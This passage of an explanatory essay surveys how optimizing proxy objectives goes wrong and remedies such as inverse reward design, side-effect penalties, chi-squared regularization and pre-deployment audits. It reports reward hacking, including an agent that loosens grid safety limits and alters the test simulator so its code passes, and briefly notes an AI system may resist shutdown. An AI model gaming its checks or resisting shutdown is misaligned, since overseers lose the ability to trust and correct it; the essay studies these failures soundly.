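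Another option is to split the objective into parts. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides a maze into regions and counts the reward from each region as a separate objective. A robot that does well in one unusual region can then survive even if its total is poor. With 16 or 64 objectives, this approach outperformed MAP-Elites, a well-known method for preserving variety. So it may be enough to avoid summing the rewards too early, without rewarding novelty.

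MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, sorts solutions into cells by behavior and keeps the best one in each, so a mediocre solution of a rare kind does not have to compete with an excellent one of a common kind. One weakness is that someone has to choose the cells in advance. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) avoids this by adjusting each solution's score according to its competition, and significantly outperformed existing methods on standard tests.

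AI systems for scientific discovery use similar ideas. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models rewrite computer programs and scores the results automatically. It stores earlier programs in a database that combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate populations that evolve in parallel, so that the highest-scoring program does not replace all the others. The objective still defines success, but it has less effect on which ideas are kept long enough to be useful.

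### Filters on training text

Developers of language models also decide what to keep, starting with the training text. The internet contains far more text than they want to use, so they filter it automatically. Two older studies show what such filters can remove.

OpenAI trained the quality filter for GPT-3's web data to prefer pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a copy of this filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher ratings to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim, which a reader might expect "quality" to mean.

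A cruder filter deletes every page that contains a word from a blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues estimated that one such filter, used to make a large public collection of web text, removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. Such filtering adds to the dialect bias in reward models, because a model learns less about a dialect when its training data contains little of it.

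The deleted pages still exist on the web, so in that sense the knowledge is unused. But users of the finished model cannot recover it by asking a better question, and the developers can restore it only by retraining the model. These two filters date from models that are several generations old, and current filters may be better or worse.

### How a reward narrows what a model writes

Later in training, a reward can narrow the model's output even if the text it learned from was varied. In a common method, developers train a chatbot to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training finds the exact optimum, each answer y has a new probability proportional to

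p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief. The reward model scores the river at 1.0 and the thief at 0.8, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.05. The river then becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the thief, and its share of the answers rises from half to 98 percent, though raters may barely have preferred it. If the scores were equal, both comparisons would keep their original share. The penalty preserves variety among answers with equal scores, but real scores are rarely exactly equal.

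### Sameness in what models write

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are when a question has many good answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and chose 100 for the main test. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and calculated how similar pairs of answers were on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

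When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. A plot of 25 models' metaphors about time showed two prominent groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

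Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had no good baseline for how similar answers to the same request should be. It compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format.

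Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The typical similarity within a pair was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two or three times the share among pairs with different ideas, a much smaller excess than the original comparison suggests.

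The metaphors are clearer evidence than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues took 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the answers, thieves in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. These figures contradict the description of two main groups, but they don't suggest that the models are more varied. However, time is an unusually favourable example for showing a lack of variety, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics in a new test.

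Neither study compared the models with people. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and perhaps most people would write it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

The cause of this sameness is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that models may have learned from text written by other models. They also found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely on answers that raters disagreed about, which fits the idea that a single score discourages unusual answers. But they did not compare models before and after training on a reward, so the study cannot show how much of the sameness the reward caused.

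Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, which in effect tested whether the missing variety was destroyed or only unused. They told the models, for example, to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most language models would say. Among answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, so some of the variety was still there. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and up to 45 percent of the new answers were too unclear to classify.

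Schaeffer and colleagues use this result to dispute a claim they quote from the original study, that solutions are needed "at the model training level". In another version of that study, Jiang and colleagues call methods that need no retraining an important part of the solution, but object that relying on them alone leaves too much to users. This objection seems reasonable, since someone who asks a chatbot for ideas may not know that other users got the same first idea.

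### Whether AI narrows science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar narrowing in research across 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

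Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how widely each sample spread. Samples of AI papers typically spread 4.63 percent less than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers take this as a sign that many people are working separately on a popular problem.

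Scientists have good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. If careers depend on papers and citations, and AI produces both fastest where data are plentiful, researchers will tend to move there, narrowing science even if no AI system was given that goal. The study found that AI use across topics was related to how much data was available, but hardly at all to funding priority or existing impact.

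Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, which is stronger than their evidence supports. AI papers make up only 0.75 percent of the total, so a narrower range among them does not show that science as a whole covers less. AI papers could even have added topics that nobody would otherwise have studied. Papers that share any one method, such as a particular kind of microscope, might also cluster more than papers in general. A comparison with other new methods would help show whether the clustering is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate chatbots, and their results since 2023 are preliminary.

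However, they also found that an AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a 3.46 percent wider range than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it. The narrowing therefore comes from which problems researchers start with, not from a lack of directions for later work.

Some concentration is useful, because overlapping work can confirm earlier results and turn them into practical solutions. But it leaves questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, less studied. As with the law students, nobody acquires the missing knowledge, so no later search of the records can find it. Hao and colleagues would like AI to help scientists make new observations and run experiments, as well as analyse the data they already have.

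## Objectives that are uncertain, revised or pursued with restraint

Designers cannot list everything their objective leaves out, but they may be able to build an optimizer that allows for omissions. It could treat the objective as uncertain, accept revisions to it, avoid changing things the objective does not mention, or stay close to behaviour that people already trust.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

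*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She designs its reward with only dirt and grass in mind. When the robot is in use, it comes across lava, which the reward does not penalize, and drives into it.

Their remedy is for the robot to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and only for the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

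P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β represents how well the robot assumes the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose each step is worth −1 to Alice, and the robot does not know whether she also minds it driving on grass, which would make each grass step worth −3. In training, it could take five steps, three of them on grass, or seven steps on dirt. Alice could write a reward with or without a grass penalty, and she included one, which sent the robot along the dirt. If she minds, the dirt route is worth −7 and the grass route −11, so with β at 1 she would include the penalty about 98 percent of the time. If she doesn't mind, the routes are worth −7 and −5, and she would include it 12 percent of the time. A robot that started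 with even odds should now be 89 percent sure that she minds.

Lava is different because no training route crossed it. Alice had as much reason to write this reward if lava is deadly as if it is harmless, so the robot's odds don't change. Suppose those odds are even, and that deadly lava subtracts a further 50 from the reward for each step on it. The robot can now go straight to the target in six steps, two of them on lava, or take a ten-step detour on dirt. Under the written reward, the direct route scores −6 and the detour −10. But the direct route's expected value, allowing for the uncertainty, is −56, so the robot takes the detour. It would do so whenever the chance that lava is deadly was above 4 percent.

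Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning, which makes the robot even more cautious. They also use the method against reward hacking. In one test, two sensors whose readings always matched in training give conflicting readings for some squares, one indicating the target and the other grass. A robot that takes its reward literally goes to those squares, while the uncertain robot goes to a target that both sensors indicate.

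In the harder tests, the robot had no label for lava and had to detect that its raw sensor readings were unfamiliar. The method still avoided lava and substantially outperformed taking the reward literally. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot in a 3-D environment. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three. These results are encouraging, but a designer can overlook far more in a hospital or a city than in simulated terrain.

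The method also takes a lot of computation. The robot has to work out how well every other reward that Alice might have written would have performed, which means solving a separate planning problem for each one. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the training behaviour β times and learn from those imaginary demonstrations.

### Where the uncertainty runs out

A robot can only be uncertain about possibilities that it represents. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the possible true rewards can include ones the designer could not have written, such as a penalty for lava that Alice never thought of. But if the robot's sensors can't distinguish lava from dirt, every reward it considers will score them equally. If none of those rewards depends on noise, the robot will drive past bedroom windows at three in the morning without being uncertain about whether it should.

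Considering a wider set of possible objectives helps, but it can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as possibly dangerous will avoid a wooden bridge as carefully as it avoids lava.

More evidence from the designer also helps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as evidence of a single intention. This reduced the designers' work and improved performance. An environment containing lava would have resolved the robot's uncertainty about it, but the designer would have had to anticipate lava to include one.

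The protection also weakens as the robot learns. Suppose asking Alice about lava takes as long as one step. With the numbers above, asking is worthwhile if the chance that lava is deadly is between about 1 and 75 percent. The robot takes the detour without asking if the chance is higher, and crosses the lava without asking if it is lower.

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but that confidence depends partly on β, which somebody has to choose. Raising β from 1 to 2 makes the robot 98 percent sure about grass instead of 89 percent, with no new evidence. If none of the rewards it considers is right, further evidence can make it confident in whichever wrong one fits best, and from then on it is an ordinary optimizer with a fixed proxy.

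### Revising the proxy

People could instead keep control of the objective and change it as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of limited resources so that, at regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a proxy or switches it off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Before the person can react, the robot could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy.

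They then prove that a proxy works for a while if it includes the attributes that yield the most extra utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, any rise in such a proxy also raises true utility. Once the robot has moved far enough to change which attributes rank highest, the person supplies a new proxy. The robot must not change the world faster than people can respond or interfere with their ability to change its objective.

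In the content recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement started at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, so revenue and engagement had twice the sensitivity of the other two. The designers' proxy was therefore the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum of 20, so the person should stop the robot.

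The guarantee does not apply at some other starting points. At (3, 3, 3, 8.5), utility is only 17.5, but three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy can include only two of them, the robot might take resources from the third instead of from well-being, which is plentiful.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this remedy requires. Finding the sensitivities means measuring every attribute, including those that are difficult or impossible to measure, and how much each contributes to true utility.

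The objection is strong against the theorem but weaker against revising objectives in practice. The person revising the objective needs only a ranking, and the designers of a recommender may well know that its users get too little variety without being able to quantify it. Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. Using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them can sometimes prevent it too, though all of them may omit the same thing.

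### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule that requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They optimize the best proxy they have, stop if true utility starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before continuing. The rule does not guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, since utility may fall from the first step.

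The recommender example suggests that it can be enough for designers to know roughly whether utility is rising or falling. Utility peaks at 20, when the proxy score is 10, and falls slowly at first. If the designers' surveys couldn't detect a drop smaller than one point, they would stop the optimization at a proxy score of about 12.6, with utility still at 19. Full optimization would have reduced utility to 14.1.

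Delay is a more serious problem. Under the rule, the German foresters would have carried on for about a century, until the decline in their spruce became clear. Neth also points out that people may misjudge the cause of a decline, since a natural disaster can make things worse while the proxy is working well. By the same reasoning, good luck can hide the damage from a bad proxy. Legal or institutional pressures may keep an organization optimizing after everyone has noticed the harm, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth considers that last problem more tractable than finding a perfect proxy for every situation.

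### Penalties for side effects

A robot could also have a general reason to leave things alone. In the simplest version, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the robot must keep every attribute that its proxy objective omits exactly as it was. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed.

Under this rule, the recommender would use up its slack and stop with revenue and engagement at 3.74 and the other two still at 6. Utility would be 19.5, close to the maximum. But if there had been no slack at the start, the recommender could only have shifted resources between revenue and engagement, even if users wanted a different trade. Combining the rule with revision avoids this. At each step, the person gives the recommender a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the recommender holds the rest constant. From (3, 3,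 3, 8.5), it would convert surplus well-being into revenue, then into engagement, and so on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible state, though it again requires someone to know the sensitivities.

A real robot cannot keep everything constant, so researchers have proposed penalizing it for changing too much. One proposal compares the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI system had never existed. Two later methods base the penalty on what a change makes impossible.

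*Relative reachability* penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Moving a chair incurs a small penalty because the agent can move it back. Breaking a vase incurs a larger one because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, which could be half the states it considers.

*Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent additional goals, which it does not pursue, and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them. If one of these goals is to carry a vase to a table, breaking the vase makes the goal unattainable, so the agent is penalized for it. The penalty also applies to actions that increase the agent's ability to achieve the goals, which discourages it from acquiring power it does not need.

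Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation have the advantage of not requiring the designer to name the vase in the main objective, but both can still fail to protect it. If the agent's description of the world contains only the positions of the robot and the box, breaking the vase doesn't change the state of the room as the agent describes it, so relative reachability imposes no penalty. Attainable utility preservation imposes none either if the vase doesn't affect any of the additional goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that robustly protecting a large and unknown set of attributes will remain difficult.

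A more detailed description of the world creates the opposite problem. Everything a robot does moves some air and wears down some carpet, so the penalty has to weight some changes more heavily than others. Deciding which changes matter is close to the original problem of writing the objective.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

People often already have an acceptable way of doing a task. They may not be able to say what makes it acceptable, but an optimizer that stays close to it will probably preserve much of what they value.

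*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a guarantee. One of its examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an optimizer that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps with autonomous cars, so that highway traffic moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

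Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy and the true reward can still differ by any amount in situations that never occur under that policy, such as a permanently blocked ramp.

To measure how far a new policy π has moved from the base policy, they use the chi-squared divergence:

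χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of the time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. If the base policy does something 1 percent of the time and otherwise does something else, raising this to 2 percent gives a divergence of only 0.01, but raising it to 50 percent gives about 24.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

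where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of the standard deviation of each reward under it. The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy would never do. With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.8 and a divergence of 1 is certain to have a true gain of at least 0.25. Pushing the proxy gain to 1.2 might require a divergence of 6.25, and the bound would then be −0.375, so the policy with the higher score might be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the optimizer to maximize the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

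The KL penalty, the usual penalty in chatbot training, compares only the probabilities of a model's actions, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations the model ends up in. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a minor change in behaviour, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps, which now include many language models.

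The chi-squared penalty is also much harsher than the KL penalty on very unusual behaviour. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy, its KL term is about 7 and its chi-squared term is about 1,000.

The table shows the median true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage from restrictions, and the diabetes proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to health. In the chatbot test, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one. In the tomato test, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

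| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

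Optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy in every test, while adding the chi-squared penalty always produced a better one. In the traffic and diabetes tests, the penalized optimizer achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic test it achieved only 11 percent, so optimizing safely can mean giving up most of the benefit.

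These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and a real-world designer does not have it. The method also protects only what the base policy protects. If a hospital's current practice neglects some patients, an optimizer that stays close to that practice will probably neglect them too. The penalty would also discourage welcome surprises such as AlphaGo's move 37.

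### Preparing for the worst reward

The designer also has to know the correlation, and many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Writing g for the proxy gain, they derive the bound

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

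For the policy with a proxy gain of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.28, slightly more than the earlier 0.25. The new bound guarantees larger gains, but both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the new one does not show that any additional policy is better than the base policy.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in how the original method estimated divergence. The method trained a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, but did not train it enough, so the optimizer still reached situations that the base policy never did. The next table gives each policy's worst-case reward in standard deviations, excluding runs that reached such situations. The base policy scores zero by definition.

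| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Original penalty, better-trained network | −13,500 | −4.5 million | −8.8 | not tested | −1.09 |
| Worst-case training | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

Worst-case training was much safer than the original method in most of the tests, though the better-trained network did better on this measure in the tomato test. All the worst-case scores were negative, however, so someone who cared only about the worst case should have kept the base policy. Under the true rewards, policies from worst-case training beat the base policy in all five tests. They did worse than the original method in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tests, but better in the pandemic and diabetes tests.

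The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. In the traffic test, a policy trained with a correlation of 0.3 had a worst case of −268, while one trained with 0.9 scored about −95,000 when Liu and colleagues evaluated it at 0.3. They suggest starting with a moderate value if the true correlation is unknown.

Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many bizarre reward functions. When Liu and colleagues calculated its worst case using the proxy's features, the result was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But when they used the true reward's features, including ones missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee covered every weighting of the features given to the optimizer, and it failed because the true reward included others.

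### How much information a safe objective needs

All these methods require people to supply something besides the objective, such as a list of possible rewards, regular corrections or a trusted policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) examines what happens when people give an extremely capable optimizer only a fixed objective that scores outcomes.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two benchmarks. The first is the best result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without knowledge of the environment or people's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill, which would probably rearrange the world in ways that almost nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between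 these two. In this model, danger comes from competence rather than from random behaviour.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance.

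The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about people's true preferences if the result is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The designer does not know beforehand which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify about 1/p safe ones for at least one to be available.

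Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The estimate depends mostly on how rare safe outcomes are. If the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best result is 1, and the theorem's figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, then D is only about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, which is manageable. The requirement becomes impractical only if a skilled agent with an arbitrary objective would almost never produce a tolerable world. I find that plausible for an agent that can reshape the whole world, but much less so for one that can only edit a spreadsheet.

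A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the proxy can contain, some choice of proxy and limit on optimization lets the agent do better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Like the penalties above, the limit keeps the agent close to a harmless starting point. The theorem does not specify where to set the limit or how large the benefit will be.

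### The assumptions, and systems trained by imitation

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a power cut on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups of equal value, but the groups are still independent of each other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that the requirement would stay just as large, using a special case in which similar outcomes are always possible or impossible together. Their argument relies heavily on this assumption, because a large group of outcomes should normally be easier to reach than any single member of it. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

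The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. It doesn't cover revising the objective along the way or letting the agent ask questions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recommend studying both approaches.

Language models fit these assumptions only partly. Developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, which scores each choice by how well it matches a human one, regardless of its consequences. The resulting policy already reflects much of what people want, unlike the uninformed policies in the theorem. Developers then train the models on rewards for outcomes, such as passing a set of tests, but they often penalize large departures from the earlier model and stop long before the highest possible score. A model kept close to human behaviour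 in these ways is not the perfect maximizer that the theorem describes.

The fit may improve as developers rely more on rewards for outcomes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, and in each pair the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more often. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy state that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they acknowledge that a deployed model with fixed parameters no longer explicitly optimizes that objective, and they leave open when such a model would behave as if it did.

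## Reviewing and documenting an objective before deployment

An organization can also examine an objective before any system optimizes it. The simplest way is to write down what the system should achieve and the quantity it will actually raise or predict, then ask whom the difference between them would harm. This takes little effort, but it works only if someone can say what the system should achieve.

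### How practitioners choose objectives

Often nobody can say at first what an objective should achieve. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people in the United States who build optimization models for areas such as healthcare, logistics and education for *It Was a Magical Box*. Clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague, and sometimes contradictory. The developers turned them into formulas through repeated meetings, emails and site visits. One compared the work to a flywheel in which the developer formulates the problem, shows the client a solution, collects feedback and returns to the question "what's really your goal?"

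Some developers write a requirements document in ordinary language before they write any mathematics. The document is a good place to look for omissions because people who can't read the formula can still read it. These developers and their clients also agree on a measure of success, such as lower costs or higher revenue. One consultant said that some problems clients bring as optimization problems need a change in how the business works.

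The developers said they got their knowledge from business, technical and customer experts. A patient or a neighbour would presumably be consulted only if the client considered them a stakeholder. The study had only 15 participants, six of them doctoral students, so it is better evidence of how objectives can arise than of how they usually do.

### Comparing the ideal target with the actual one

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives healthcare organizations a procedure for comparing what an algorithm should predict with what it actually predicts. The playbook grew partly out of the study of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of health needs. An organization first lists every algorithm it uses or is developing and makes a senior person responsible for the list. For each algorithm, it writes down the ideal target, which is what the algorithm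 should predict, and the actual target. The people who use an algorithm may not know its actual target. In the playbook's example, a team leader calls a product a "risk engine", and the auditor finds out what it predicts only by reading the developer's promotional materials.

The ideal target depends on the decision. Nearly every emergency department in the United States uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide which patients to see first. The ideal target for that decision is whether a patient has a condition that needs immediate attention, but the index's actual target combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use.

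The next step is to list the people the difference affects. Equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources depending on their race and insurance. Suppose an insured patient and an uninsured patient arrive with the same early signs of a serious infection. If staff usually order a blood test and a scan for insured patients but only a blood test for uninsured ones, an accurate prediction of resource use will make the uninsured patient look less urgent.

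An auditor can do all of this on paper. Measuring the gap takes data, but past records are enough, so the auditor can measure it before a new system affects any patient. At a large academic medical center, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. They translated the answers into diagnoses, laboratory studies and outcomes in the hospital's records, and found that the index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

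The right measure of the gap also depends on the decision. A quick assessment in an emergency department is cheap, while missing a critical condition can be fatal, so the auditor should mainly compare the share of critical cases that the index catches in each group. If two groups each have 50 critical cases and the index gives priority to 45 in one group and 35 in the other, it catches 90 percent and 70 percent. A place in a care-management program is expensive, and giving it to a healthier patient takes it from a sicker one, so there the auditor should compare the needs of patients from different groups who have equal scores. The playbook recommends a chart with the score on the horizontal axis, the ideal target on the vertical axis and a line for each group. If the lines separate, the same score corresponds to different needs in different groups.

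As in the cost study, hospital records can understate the gap, so the playbook recommends several measures of the ideal target. For triage, deaths soon after a visit would be a useful measure because they do not depend on which tests the staff ordered.

Finally, the organization changes the target or stops using the algorithm. It can often retrain a model on the measure that revealed the gap. If it lacks the data, it may be able to collect them. One of the playbook's partners wanted to help people with diabetes control their blood sugar, but many patients had never had the relevant test. Treating them as healthy would train a model to overlook people who rarely see a doctor. The partner trained the model only on patients who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to mail home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. The results would also help check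 the model, since untested patients may differ from those it was trained on.

Some algorithms are easier to give up than others. An emergency department can't stop ranking patients, since seeing them in order of arrival would probably be worse. But a clinic could manage without a model that predicts missed appointments, a type of model the playbook also considers at high risk of bias. The clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but the model learns from all missed appointments, including those of patients who couldn't get there. If the clinic double-books the slots of patients with the highest scores, those with the worst access to care will get the most crowded appointments.

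### Reward Reports

A review before launch describes the world before the system has started to change it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a six-part document that designers write before launch and keep revising afterwards. It is intended for any system that its developers repeatedly update with new data, not only those that use reinforcement learning.

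| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the period during which the reward applies |
| Optimization intent | The goal in words, the metrics in the reward, other metrics that need watching, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whose interests it affects, and how people can contest its decisions |
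| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, how they measure its components, and which effects they left outside the model |
| Evaluation | The results of tests, and how far they apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what should trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

The optimization intent is closest to the playbook's comparison of targets. Designers have to explain why the reward leaves out each of the other metrics they watch. For the boat race, OpenAI's researchers might have listed points as the reward and finishing the course as a metric to watch. They would then have had to explain why the reward didn't include finishing.

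The revisions matter because people react to a system. Designers can test a chatbot's replies before launch, but they can hardly predict how its users will change the way they write or search for information. A report can name events that trigger a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group that can request an audit. In the UK's liver scheme, the widening gap in waiting times between younger and older patients could have triggered a review.

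Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that reviews before launch miss too much because data, users and uses change afterwards. They want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously and estimate the risk that a system is violating stated limits. This requires someone to state the limits first, but the paper notes that much work on AI safety still assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it, which gives an auditor very little to measure.

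The main worked example of a Reward Report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from Meta's published documents and correspondence with the designers. It raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who can veto its public operation.

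Gilbert and colleagues also prepared reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and set up a public repository for contributions. These examples show that people can fill in the format, but not that companies have adopted it, which would mean keeping a report up to date for as long as a product is in use. Companies have a reason to hesitate, since an honest log would record every fault they found in their own objective.

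### Objectives that should fail review

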